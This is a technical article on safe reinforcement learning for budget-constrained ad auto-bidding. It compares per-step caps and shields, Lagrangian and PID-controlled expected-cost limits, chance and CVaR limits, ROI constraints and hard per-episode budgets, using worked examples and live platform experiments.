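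Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a similar device for actions on a continuous scale, such as the force of a motor. Their safety layer learns from logs how much an action changes a reading such as a temperature. It then makes the smallest correction that keeps the next reading within its limit:

minimise ½‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to c̄(s) + g(s)·a ≤ C

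Here μ(s) is the action the policy proposes, c̄(s) is the current reading, g(s) is the predicted effect of one unit of action, and C is the limit. If a data centre is at 25 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and each unit of action adds 1 °C, the layer reduces a proposed action of 4 to 2. In four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, agents with this layer never broke a limit, even during training. Agents that only lost reward for going near the limits broke them often.

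Dalal and colleagues explain that this works in a cooling system or a robot arm because adjusting one action, or a few, is enough to stay within the limits. They warn that staying within limits may be intractable in general, because some actions have effects that show up much later.

### No single guilty bid

Mou and colleagues argue that a safety function that judges each state and action immediately is not appropriate for bidding. A robot is in danger as soon as it dashes at a wall, but an advertiser is harmed only if the day as a whole turns out badly. Whether one bid contributes to a bad day depends on the bids that follow. An oddly high bid is acceptable if the agent bids reasonably afterwards and the total reward stays high, but a reasonable bid does not prevent a bad day if the agent then keeps bidding far too high.

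In the example campaign, a steady step spends 10 yuan and brings half a conversion, while a fast step spends 40 yuan and brings one. The table shows each combination of a steady or fast first step with a steady or fast rest of the day.

| First step | Rest of the day | Conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 10 yuan | Steady | 48 |
| Fast, 40 yuan | Steady | 47 |
| Steady, 10 yuan | Fast | 24 |
| Fast, 40 yuan | Fast | 24 |

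In the second row, the first 40 yuan buy one conversion and the remaining 920 buy 46 at the steady price of 20 yuan each. All four days start in the same state, with 960 yuan and 96 steps left. The days in the first and third rows also share a first action, but one brings twice as many conversions as the other. Any function of only that state and action has the same value for both days.

The loss on the fast day is the sum of 24 small, equal losses. At each fast step, the advertiser gets one conversion for 40 yuan, which would have bought two at the steady price. Together, these steps halve the day's result.

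Engineers can easily turn a limit on single actions into a limit on a total. *FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, does this by counting the steps that break the limit and requiring the count to be zero. Turning a budget into a fixed limit per step is harder, because the budget leaves open how much each step may use and engineers have to decide that in advance.

People who work on driving have the opposite complaint, that a limit on total cost fits poorly when harm happens all at once. One unsafe manoeuvre may be enough to cause a crash. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy can keep its expected total cost within a limit and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour.

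### The trouble with a fixed cap

The simplest per-step check on money is a cap on what the agent may spend in one step. With T steps and a cap of k, the agent can spend at most T·k in a day. The cap alone therefore keeps spending within a budget B only if:

k ≤ B/T

For the example campaign, that is 960/96 = 10 yuan, the same as the steady rate. A cap of 40 yuan would allow total spending of 3,840 yuan, four times the budget. The advertiser could add a rule that stops the agent once it has spent 960 yuan, but the two rules together would still allow the fast day.

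A cap of 10 yuan per step rules out the fast day, but it can also reduce the number of conversions. Suppose that in eight of the 96 steps (two hours), conversions cost 15 yuan instead of 20. An agent without the cap could spend 30 yuan in each of those steps and get 16 conversions for 240 yuan. If it spreads the other 720 yuan evenly over the rest of the day, it gets another 36, for a total of 52. Under the cap, the agent can spend only 80 yuan in the cheaper steps, so it gets 5.3 conversions there and 44 elsewhere, or about 49 in total.

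Each yuan that the cap moves from a cheap step to an ordinary one loses 1/15 − 1/20 = 1/60 of a conversion. In this example, the cap moves 160 yuan and reduces the day's conversions by 5%. If the cheap steps could absorb 60 yuan each, the agent without the cap would reach 56 conversions, and the cap would reduce that by 12%. A fixed cap therefore loses few conversions for a campaign whose opportunities are spread evenly, but many for one that makes most of its sales in a short evening peak.

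The cap can also cause underdelivery. Suppose that in each of 24 steps during the night, the agent can spend only 4 yuan on worthwhile auctions. It saves 6 yuan per step, but the cap prevents it from spending the savings later, so 144 yuan remain at midnight.

How the cap takes effect also matters. An agent that bids at the fast level reaches 10 yuan about a quarter of the way through each step. If the system then shuts it out until the next step begins, the money lasts until midnight, but the agent still pays 40 yuan per conversion and ends the day with 24 conversions, no better than on the fast day. To reach the steady day's 48, a shield has to lower the bid level, so that the agent bids throughout the step and wins only the cheaper impressions.

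No upper cap catches the slow day, when the agent spends 2 yuan per step. A minimum of 8 yuan per step would catch it, but would also force the agent to buy at 3 a.m., at whatever price its rivals set. Combining that minimum with a maximum of 10 would leave the agent hardly anything to decide.

Checking the cost per conversion at each step could catch the fast agent, which pays 40 yuan for each conversion, but that cost is often undefined for a single step. At a steady pace, a step brings only half a conversion on average, so if conversions arrive independently, about 61% of steps on a good day bring none. Predicted conversions would fill these gaps, but if the model overestimates them, an expensive step looks cheap, which is one way overbidding starts.

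A cap on the bid level is better than either of these, and one set slightly above the right level for the day would stop the fast agent in its first step. But the advertiser doesn't know the right level in advance, because it depends on auctions that haven't happened yet, and the agent's job is to find it.

Much of the difficulty comes from keeping the limit fixed. Tomashevskiy notes that a fixed shield does not express the cumulative budget, because it permits the same cost however much the agent has already used. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven common kinds of safety constraint and find that per-step and total limits are more closely connected when the per-step limit can change over time.

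### Where the argument goes too far

The argument against per-step checks works for the fast day, but Mou and colleagues state it too strongly. They write that any action in any state would be safe as long as the rewards of the whole episode stay high. A single action can make that condition impossible to meet, because no later bid can make up for spending the whole budget in the first 15 minutes. In their simulation, an impression can cost up to 1,000 yuan, so 36 purchases at that price within one step would use up a budget of 31,000 to 36,000 yuan. Another table in the same paper gives budgets of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, but those would still buy only 100 to 200 impressions at the top price, few enough to fit into one busy step. This is a worst case, since most impressions will cost much less.

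In their experiments, Mou and colleagues accept a loss of up to 5% compared with the policy already in use. If the steady day is the standard, the agent has to reach at least 45.6 conversions. Suppose it wastes x yuan in one step and spends the rest of the budget on conversions at 20 yuan each. It ends the day with (960 − x)/20 conversions, so the loss stays within 5% as long as x is at most 48 yuan. A cap of 48 yuan per step would therefore prevent any single step from causing a larger loss. But every step of the fast day would also pass, because those steps cost only 40 yuan each.

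The checks fail because the state doesn't include the agent's future policy, although it does include the remaining budget and the time left. At 3 a.m. on the fast day, the state shows that half the budget is gone and 84 steps remain. If the agent slows down and buys conversions at 20 yuan each from then on, the day ends with 36 conversions, compared with 24 if it carries on as before.

Shields can also handle some quantities that build up or run down, such as the water in the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded an agent that plays the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before it runs out of oxygen. Oxygen is a kind of budget, but running out of it is bad at any time, and the submarine can prevent that by surfacing early enough. Running out of advertising budget is bad at 6 a.m. but fine at midnight, and the obvious way to prevent it is to stop bidding, which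 causes underdelivery.

A shield must also allow for the worst case that its model of the environment permits, which is demanding in an auction. In the simulation by Mou and colleagues, an impression's value is at most 1, so an agent never pays more than its bid level for one impression. To rule out overspending in a step of 500 impressions, a shield would have to cap the bid level at the remaining budget divided by 500. At the start of the day, that cap would be 62 to 72 yuan, although bid levels can go up to 1,000. No shield can rule out underdelivery, because in the worst case rivals outbid the agent in every auction that day and it sells nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

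### Checks that estimate the rest of the day

Mou and colleagues' conclusion needs another qualification, because the Q function is also a function of state and action, and its value includes the rewards expected over the rest of the day. Zhao and colleagues describe several methods that use a function of this kind. In one, called Conservative Safety Critics, a learned function estimates how likely an action is to lead to harm, and is designed to overestimate it. The agent keeps drawing new actions until the estimate falls below a threshold.

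A similar check for the worked campaign could add the conversions so far to those steady bidding would bring over the rest of the day, and require a total of at least 45.6. The total starts at 48, and each fast step lowers it by one. The check would accept two fast steps and reject the third, half an hour into the day. It would also eventually respond to the slow day, once too little time remained to spend the money at a reasonable price.

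This is still a per-step check, though far better than a fixed cap. It depends on an accurate estimate and on a steady policy that can take over when the check rejects an action. Zhao and colleagues point out that an imperfect estimate weakens the guarantee. Mou and colleagues similarly object that the safety layer's predictions can be wrong in situations that its training data don't cover. Their own method also limits each bid level, by keeping it close to what an existing policy would choose, but they derive the permitted distance from the loss they will accept over the whole day. Their objection is therefore best read as applying to checks that ignore the rest of the episode.

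A designer could go further and accept only the action that a trusted policy would choose in each state. This would guarantee the trusted policy's results but leave the learning agent no freedom. A very loose cap on each action gives the agent plenty of freedom but no useful guarantee about the day's total. A designer who uses per-step checks to limit a total has to choose a point between these extremes.

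### When memory is not enough

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that some limits always force this kind of choice. They study limits on the probability of failure over a whole run, which an agent can use up gradually, much like money. In one example, the limit is 20% and the run has three stages. Each of the first two offers a harmless action and a risky one with a 10% chance of failure, and the third carries a 10% chance whatever the agent does. Taking one risky action brings the total chance of failure to 19%, which is within the limit, but taking both brings it to 27.1%. A check at the second stage therefore has to know what the agent did at the first.

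A shield can solve that problem by keeping a record of the past, but a limit on the probability of failure is harder to enforce. Suppose an agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In each state it can choose a safe action or one that certainly ends in failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the bad action only in A meets the limit, and so does a policy that chooses it only in B. A shield that leaves both policies alone has to permit the bad action in both states, so it also permits a policy that always fails. No shield can therefore enforce this limit without interfering with some policy that would have met it. The shield works only with the path the agent has taken, whereas the limit also depends on what the agent would have done on other paths.

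Spending limits raise the same problem when they apply to an average. Suppose half of all days are busy, half are quiet, and average spending must not exceed 960 yuan a day. An agent can meet this limit by spending 1,920 yuan on busy days and nothing on quiet ones, or the reverse. If it spends 1,920 yuan on a busy day, a check on that spending alone can't show whether it would stay within the limit, because that depends on what it would spend on quiet days.

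Heck and colleagues also describe three ways to design a shield despite this problem. An optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour on every path it can't observe. In their experiments, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and it does not guarantee that the limit is kept. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths, which provides the guarantee, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a classical shield that allows only the safest actions. A third design starts from those safest actions and adds behaviour from logs whenever the enlarged set is still safe. It keeps the guarantee and permits much more than the pessimistic shield, though it may need many logged cases.

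This difficulty does not arise when the limit allows no violations. As Heck and colleagues note, the classical shield is then safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. A rule that daily spending must never exceed 960 yuan is one such limit, provided that the state includes the remaining budget.

### Checks worth keeping

Per-step checks are still the right way to limit harm that a single step can do. A cap well above normal spending, such as 48 yuan in the worked campaign, limits the damage from a faulty value estimate or a misplaced decimal point and rarely restricts an agent that is working properly. It can't replace a daily limit, because the agent can waste just under the cap in step after step.

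A check before each auction can also prevent overdelivery. In a second-price auction the winner never pays more than its bid, so an agent that never bids more than its remaining budget can't exceed it. This holds only if each payment reaches the account before the next bid. If the agent bids in many auctions at once, the system has to set money aside for every bid that might win. If charges arrive hours later, as they did at DoorDash, it has to allow for those too. Even then, the check doesn't prevent the agent from exhausting its budget early.

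Some harms in advertising are immediate, like a collision. If an advertiser has ruled out certain websites, a single ad on one of them breaks the rule, and better placements later can't make up for it. A list of forbidden sites prevents this without any estimate of how the rest of the day will go.

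## Limits on the average, on the chance of a breach and on the worst cases

If harm depends on the day's total, a designer can limit that total. But traffic and prices vary, so the same policy produces different totals on different days, and the designer also has to choose which days must stay within the limit. The most common constraint in safe reinforcement learning limits only the average daily total.

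### A limit on expected total cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) gives every step a cost as well as a reward and limits the expected total cost of an episode:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

The usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In bidding, cₜ can be the money spent in step t and d the budget. E is the average over all the days the policy might produce.

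Many papers discount costs in the same way as rewards, which makes little sense for money. With γ = 0.99, the 960 yuan spent on the steady day discount to only 619. An agent could therefore spend 15.5 yuan per step, or 1,489 yuan a day, and still meet a discounted limit of 960. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses undiscounted totals for its limits, and a budget needs an undiscounted limit too.

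### Learning the price of spending

Engineers usually train such an agent with the Lagrange multiplier that also produces the bidding rule. The agent maximises

L = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

so it pays λ conversions for every yuan it spends. Here λ stays fixed while the agent bids and changes only between rounds of training. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of days and average the total spending. This gives an estimate of J_C.
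2. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)), where K is a small step size.
3. Adjust the policy a little so that it earns more reward after paying the new price.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price of constraint violation. The multiplier rises while average cost is above the limit and falls once the policy keeps it below. Adding the multiplier to an existing training algorithm takes only small code changes, but the textbook warns that the method can oscillate.

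The second step causes the oscillation because it keeps adding up past breaches. Suppose the right price for the worked campaign is 25 conversions per thousand yuan, so an extra conversion is worth buying for up to 40 yuan. The agent starts training at that price but spends 1,200 yuan a day. In each round, the price rises by one point for every 40 yuan of overspending, and the agent then cuts its daily spending by 20 yuan for every point the price is above 25. Both rules also work in reverse. The last two columns show the same campaign with a correction explained below.

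| Round | Price | Daily spending | Price, corrected | Daily spending, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1,200 | 25 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 31 | 1,080 | 37 | 960 |
| 2 | 34 | 900 | 31 | 840 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 750 | 25 | 840 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 705 | 22 | 900 |
| 5 | 20.9 | 788 | 22 | 960 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 956 | 23.5 | 990 |
| 7 | 16.5 | 1,127 | 25 | 990 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 1,214 | 25.8 | 975 |

Under the plain update, the price peaks just as spending drops below 960, so the agent keeps cutting. By round 6 it spends almost exactly its budget, but the price has fallen so far that spending shoots up again. In this simple model the swings never die out. If the training runs on live campaigns, the advertiser overspends in the upper half of each swing and loses sales in the lower half.

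Stooke and colleagues recognised the plain update as what control engineers call integral control, which reacts only to the accumulated error. Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard device in industry that combines three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current breach J_C − d, I is the sum of past breaches, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost. The proportional term K_P·Δ, which is the correction in the table, raises the price at once when spending is too high and removes that increase as soon as spending is back within the limit. The derivative term K_D·∂ raises the price while cost is still rising towards the limit.

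The tests used Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards. Under the plain update, the number of hazard contacts oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the tasks. A larger step size reduced the swings, but it made the penalty weight jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept rewards high over a wide range of step sizes.

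*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that the integral term grows very quickly if the limit is tight and the starting policy is far from safe, and replaces the sum of past breaches with a weighted average. But once training settles, a weighted average of breaches equals the current breach, so the penalty weight can stay above zero only if the agent keeps exceeding the limit slightly. A plain sum doesn't have this problem, which is why Stooke and colleagues consider the integral term necessary.

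*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows further from control engineering. Its method estimates how much of the change in cost comes from anything other than the Lagrange multiplier, such as the policy's own drift, and cancels it out. It also starts with a loose limit near the current cost and tightens it gradually. With one common training algorithm, a simulated car pushing a box exceeded its limit 68% of the time during training under the plain update, 62% under PID and 42% under the new method. In another task, with a different algorithm, the figures were 75%, 73% and 71% respectively, so the gain varies a lot. The loose initial limit is harmless in a simulator but would permit real overspending in a live campaign.

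### When the cost estimate is wrong

Even a perfectly tuned price goes wrong if the estimate of J_C is wrong. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that agents trained on data from earlier policies tend to underestimate their costs, for the same reason that they tend to overestimate rewards. An error in estimated reward may do little harm as long as better actions still rank above worse ones, but the price update compares estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the agent spends 1,000 yuan a day, the estimate is 940 and the limit is between the two, the price falls when it should rise.

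To correct this, they train several cost estimators from different starting points and use the mean plus k standard deviations. Suppose four estimators put the campaign's daily spending at 900, 940, 980 and 1,020 yuan. The mean is 960 and the standard deviation is about 45. With k = 0.5, the value they use in most tasks, the agent uses an estimate of 982 yuan and cuts its spending. The margin above the mean shrinks as the estimators come to agree. They also add a penalty that grows with the square of the breach, which changes the effective price to max(0, λ + c(Q̂ − d)), where Q̂ is the cautious cost estimate and c is a constant. This has much the same effect as the proportional term of a PID controller.

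### What the average hides

Suppose training succeeds completely and average daily spending settles at the budget of 960 yuan. The agent might reach that average by spending 1,920 yuan on half the days, exceeding the budget each time, and nothing on the others. Because J_C − d is still zero, the Lagrange multiplier doesn't change. An advertiser on a platform that treats the daily budget as a monthly average has accepted days like these, but an advertiser with only 960 yuan in the account hasn't.

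A limit on average daily spending restricts extreme days a little, but it doesn't give a small business much protection. If spending is never negative and averages at most 960 yuan a day, it can reach 9,600 yuan on at most one day in ten.

Averaging across advertisers hides breaches in the same way. Platforms often train one policy for many campaigns. Suppose one advertiser has a budget of 100 yuan and another has 1,900, and the policy spends 300 for the first and 1,500 for the second. Average spending is 900 yuan, below the average budget of 1,000, but the first advertiser pays three times its budget.

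*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses advertising data with limits ranging from 20 to about 2,000. Two of the methods it compares need separate training for each limit. This was impractical, so the researchers trained both on the mean limit, although a single limit can't suit both ends of that range.

Dividing each campaign's spending by its own budget helps reveal a breach. In the example, the ratios are 3 and 0.79, and their average of 1.9 exceeds 1. But if one advertiser spends three times its budget and nine others spend 70% of theirs, the average is 0.93, which hides the breach. It is better to give each campaign its own multiplier. BCORLE(λ), another method in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, includes the multiplier in the state, so that one trained policy can bid at many multipliers. The operator then searches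 for the one that suits a given limit. A neural network can also set a separate multiplier for each state, although *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this makes the oscillation worse unless the training corrects for it.

### Counting breaches and measuring the worst days

A chance limit restricts how often the total C of a day may exceed the budget B:

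P(C > B) ≤ δ

With δ = 5%, the alternating agent fails because it exceeds the budget on 50% of days. Engineers can train for this limit with the same multiplier. They set the cost to 1 in the step when total spending first exceeds B and to 0 in every other step, so the expected total cost equals the probability of a breach. The state must include the remaining budget so that the agent's actions can depend on how close it is to a breach.

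Testing a limit on the chance of a breach takes a long time for a single campaign. If days are independent, an agent that exceeds the budget on 5% of days has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 days without a breach. Two months without a breach are therefore barely enough to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%.

A chance limit also treats all breaches alike, whether the agent spends 961 yuan or 9,600. Suppose an agent spends 9,600 yuan, ten times its budget, on 5% of days and 505 yuan on the rest. Its average is about 960 yuan and it exceeds the budget on exactly 5% of days, so it meets both limits.

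The conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of breaches into account. At a level of 5%, it is the average spending on the worst 5% of days. For this agent it is 9,600 yuan, ten times a limit of 960. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 how to calculate it without sorting the days first:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α }

The number η is a threshold for bad days, and a training algorithm can learn it along with the policy. For the agent above, with α = 0.05 and η = 505, the formula gives 505 + 0.05 × 9,095 / 0.05 = 9,600.

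If the worst 5% of days average at most 960 yuan, no more than 5% of days can exceed 960. A CVaR limit therefore implies the chance limit at the same level, but it still permits some breaches. An agent that normally spends 900 yuan a day may spend 1,200 on one day in a hundred, because the worst 5% of its days then average 960. When α is 100%, a CVaR limit is a limit on the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches a limit on every day.

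The next table compares five agents under a limit of 960 yuan on the average, on the worst 5% of days, and on all but 5% of days.

| Spending pattern | Average | Days over 960 | Average of worst 5% | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 on half the days, 0 on the rest | 960 | 50% | 1,920 | Average only |
| 9,600 on 5% of days, 505 on the rest | 960 | 5% | 9,600 | Average and chance |
| 1,200 on 1% of days, 900 on the rest | 903 | 1% | 960 | All three |
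| Fast day, every day | 960 | 0% | 960 | All three |
| Slow day, every day | 192 | 0% | 192 | All three |

The three limits differ in how strictly they treat overdelivery, but none restricts early exhaustion or underdelivery. All three accept an agent that uses up its budget by 6 a.m. every day, and one that leaves 80% of it unspent.

CVaR is also hard to estimate because it depends on rare days. The worst 5% of a hundred days is only five days. An estimate based on so few examples, or on a simple assumed shape for the distribution of spending, can be badly wrong about the worst days.

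### Writing underspending as a constraint

A designer can set a minimum in a CMDP by reversing the signs. To require average spending of at least m, the designer sets the cost to −cₜ and the limit to −m. A minimum of 800 yuan rules out the slow day but not the fast day. A minimum of 40 conversions works better, because only the steady day reaches it.

A minimum can be impossible to reach, however. On a public holiday, for example, nobody may be buying, so no bid would bring 40 conversions. If a minimum stays out of reach during training, the sum of past shortfalls grows without end, and so does the multiplier, which here rewards the agent for getting closer to the target. The agent then keeps raising its bids for conversions that don't exist. A maximum on spending doesn't have this problem, because the agent can always meet it by not bidding. One way to avoid an unreachable minimum is to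 set it relative to what a trusted policy would achieve under the same conditions.

A permitted band for the cost ratio can also exclude both kinds of bad day. Li and colleagues, describing Kuaishou's *OneBid* system, write the requirement as:

C_low ≤ (total cost) / (total credited value) ≤ C_up

The credited value is what the advertiser agreed to pay for the conversions obtained, so a ratio of 1 means the campaign is exactly on target. If the worked campaign has a target CPA of 20 yuan and an allowed band of 0.8 to 1.2, the steady day passes with a ratio of 1.0. The fast day (2.0) and the slow day (0.6) fail.

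The band rejects the slow day, but only because its conversions were too cheap. It would also reject a lucky day on which the agent spent all 960 yuan and got 80 conversions at 12 yuan each, and it would accept an agent that bought one conversion for 20 yuan and then stopped. A lower bound on the ratio is therefore a poor substitute for a minimum number of conversions. It suits a platform that wants to collect the full agreed price better than it suits the advertiser.

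Bidding agents often receive the ratio as a target or a penalty instead of a strict constraint. *OneBid* gives its model the desired change in the ratio by the end of the day. If the ratio is 1.4 at noon and should finish at 1.0, the model receives −0.4. *TUGB*, the system from the Chinese retailer JD.com, multiplies the number of conversions by min((target CPA / CPA)^β, 1). With β = 2 and a target of 20 yuan, the fast day's 24 conversions count as 6.

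Even with such a penalty, an agent may breach the target deliberately. Suppose it can get 24 conversions at the target of 20 yuan each, or spend the whole budget and get 43.6 at 22 yuan each. After the penalty, the second option still counts as about 36 conversions, so the agent will choose it and miss the target. That may suit an advertiser who merely prefers a CPA near 20 yuan, but it won't suit one who loses money above 20.

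### Ratios that start the day in breach

Spending starts at zero and only rises, so an agent begins the day within its budget and stays there until the moment of a breach. A ratio such as CPA can exceed its limit early even on a good day, because there are usually no conversions after the first step and the CPA is then infinite. The advertiser can't tell from this how the day will end.

The bidding problem in the paper by Lin and colleagues is an even clearer case. Each advertiser sets a target return on investment (ROI), the sales revenue per yuan spent, and a maximum payment P for the day. The constraint is:

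total revenue > ROI × P

Every campaign starts the day in breach because its revenue is zero. Suppose each conversion in the worked campaign brings in 40 yuan and the target ROI is 1.5. The campaign needs 1,440 yuan of revenue, or 36 conversions, and on a steady day it reaches that figure at 6 p.m. Any rule that stops the agent while the constraint is unmet would stop it at midnight, so the campaign could never comply.

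This version uses the maximum payment instead of the actual payment, so it also sets a minimum on value. The slow day earns 3.3 yuan of revenue per yuan spent, more than twice the target, but fails because its total revenue is only 640 yuan. The fast day also fails, with 960 yuan.

For this reason, Lin and colleagues had to adapt Sauté, one of the methods they compared. Sauté adds the unused part of a limit to the state, and normally assumes that costs are positive and can only use the limit up. The adapted version adds the revenue shortfall to the state instead, and gives the agent a large extra reward once there is no shortfall.

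Tracking the shortfall also shows how difficult recovery has become. If the example campaign has spent 480 yuan by noon on 20 conversions, its CPA is 24. To finish at 20, it needs 28 conversions from the remaining 480 yuan, at about 17 yuan each, which may be possible in a good afternoon. If the CPA is still 24 at 10 p.m. with 100 yuan left, the campaign needs about 12 conversions at 8 yuan each, which is probably not possible.

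### Two experiments on live bidding

The two most relevant tests date from 2023 and 2024, before platforms deployed the generative agents they use now. Researchers from Sun Yat-sen University and Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, ran both. In each test, the agent multiplied a standard bid by a factor it chose between 0.5 and 1.5, aiming to maximise advertisers' total payments while meeting each advertiser's target ROI.

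For the 2023 test, Lin and colleagues trained five methods on 1.9 billion bidding records, collected over a month from 42,376 advertisers. They then ran the methods on a live platform for ten days and evaluated 486 million records from 29,660 advertisers. Each advertiser switched between the methods so that differences between advertisers would not distort the comparison. Their own method, TREBI, generates complete plans for the day and steers them towards high reward. If a plan would exceed what is left of the limit, TREBI also steers it towards lower cost.

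| Method | How it handles the limit | Payments compared with BCQ-Lagrangian | Campaign days in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREBI | Plans whole days | +7.15% | 14.69% |
| BCORLE(λ) | Price matched to each limit | +1.55% | 18.66% |
| CPQ | Treats actions missing from the data as unsafe | −0.76% | 20.75% |
| BCQ-Sauté | Adds the shortfall to the state | −2.55% | 21.49% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | One learned price | 0 | 22.94% |

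In theory, TREBI's plans meet the limit in every episode, but on the live platform about one campaign day in seven missed its target. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the platform and the large differences between limits. Another reason may be that, by their own analysis, the guarantee weakens where the training data contain few similar situations. The ranking of the methods fits the argument about averages fairly well. The method with a single learned penalty weight did worst, and the version with a weight for each limit did clearly better. But CPQ, which also trained on the mean limit, did slightly better than BCQ-Sauté, which could adapt to each limit.

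Wu and colleagues ran the 2024 test over four weeks, with 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million records. They updated the policy only between weeks, much as a cautious platform would. In the fourth week, their method, which uses deliberately high cost estimates, missed the ROI target in 17.3% of cases. Three competing methods missed it in 19.5%, 20.5% and 22.7%, and the version with a PID-controlled price in 23.1%. The methods ranked in the same order in the third week. The new method also brought in the highest payments, but the published amounts are rescaled, so they don't show by how much.

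The PID result suggests that smoothing the price doesn't help much if the cost estimate behind it is wrong. WCSAC, the method with 22.7%, limited CVaR for the worst 10% of cases instead of the average, and did no better than methods that limit the average. Wu and colleagues suspect that its way of learning the spread of costs is unstable, so the result is better evidence that CVaR is hard to estimate than that it is the wrong thing to limit.

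Both experiments measured how often campaigns missed a return target, but neither reported when during the day the money ran out. Because the agents earned reward for payments, an agent that spent an advertiser's whole budget early in the morning would have lost no reward as long as the day's revenue was high enough. The platform collects those payments, so the reward reflects its interests more directly than the advertiser's.

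### When the value of an impression is uncertain

A return constraint depends on the values of impressions, which are only predictions when the agent bids. Han, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification*, add a measure of the prediction error. They apply conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to put a range around new predictions. They set aside part of the historical data, measure how far true values lay above the predicted ones in similar cases, and take a high percentile of those gaps. Adding it to a new prediction gives an upper bound v̂ on the impression's value. The agent then bids:

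b = v̂ · (1 + λ) / (μ + λ)

Here λ is the price of the return constraint and μ is the price of the budget. Except for v̂, this is the standard rule for a campaign with both limits when values are scaled so that the required return is 1. The agent updates both prices after every auction and stops when the remaining money is less than the most one impression can cost, so it never exceeds the budget.

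The guarantee for the return constraint is weaker. Let ξ be the largest error in v̂ divided by the smallest true value. Over T auctions, total payments can exceed (1 + ξ) times the total value won by an amount that grows roughly with √T. If the largest error is as big as the smallest value, ξ is 1 and the advertiser may pay about twice what the impressions are worth. Conversion probabilities are often well below 1%, so even a small error can make ξ large.

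Han and colleagues tested the method on Alibaba's public bidding data and on logs from an e-commerce platform, with more than 80 campaigns and 23 million impressions from July 2025. They scored each method on its conversions, with a penalty for missing the CPA target, and divided the result by what the same algorithm achieved with the true conversion rates. On the e-commerce data, the adjusted values scored between 0.977 and 0.989, compared with 0.936 to 0.945 for plain predictions. On the Alibaba data, the score rose only from 0.986 to 0.991. A 2025 algorithm by Vijayan and colleagues, which learns values from auction results without a prediction model, scored between 0.85 and 0.89 on the e-commerce data and 0.19 on Alibaba's. It also took about a minute for a few thousand auctions, while Han and colleagues' method took a few hundredths of a second. Because the score combines conversions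 and the penalty, it doesn't show how often campaigns missed their targets.

The direction of the adjustment affects safety. When the adjustment is positive, Han and colleagues use the upper end of the range, which raises the bid if the prediction is uncertain. This makes sense for an agent that would otherwise miss good impressions, and it seems to have worked on their data. Other systems are more cautious. The 2024 method of Wu and colleagues raises its cost estimates when its estimators disagree, and *TUGB* deducts a penalty from the reward when its models of the market disagree. An advertiser who must not pay more than a conversion is worth would want the return constraint to use the lower end of the range, even though the agent would then win fewer impressions and might leave part of the budget unspent.

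## Hard limits that hold in every episode

An advertiser with only 960 yuan in the account needs a limit that applies to each day separately. A hard limit requires the total cost C of an episode to stay within the budget B with probability 1:

P(C ≤ B) = 1

An agent that spends 1,200 yuan on one day in a hundred breaks this limit, even if it meets limits on average spending, the chance of a breach, and spending on the worst 5% of days.

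McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter version, in which the running total must not exceed B at any point in the episode. The two versions differ only if some costs are negative. A car with a 50-litre tank can't drive a route that needs 60 litres before the first filling station, even if adding 20 litres there would bring its net use down to 40. Total advertising spending never falls, apart from refunds, so if it is within the budget at the end of the day, it was within the budget all day.

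McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy trained for an average limit or a chance limit can exceed a hard limit by any amount. Training with a smaller budget to leave a margin doesn't solve the problem, because the margin can reduce reward by any amount.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

A limit on the total concerns the whole history of the day, while an agent chooses its action from the current state. One extra number connects the two. Let bₜ be the remaining budget at the start of step t:

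b₁ = B, bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ

The agent is within the limit exactly when its remaining budget bₜ ≥ 0, so a condition on the whole history becomes a condition on the current state. If 480 yuan remain at noon, the agent is within the limit whether it spent the other 480 evenly or in one burst.

An agent that can't see its remaining budget must either leave money unspent or risk overspending. Suppose an advertiser with 960 yuan wants two ad placements. The first costs 400 or 800 yuan with equal probability, and the second costs 500. An agent that sees its remaining budget buys the first, then buys the second if at least 500 yuan are left, and gets 1.5 placements on average. An agent that doesn't see it can buy only one placement if it must never exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu show that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

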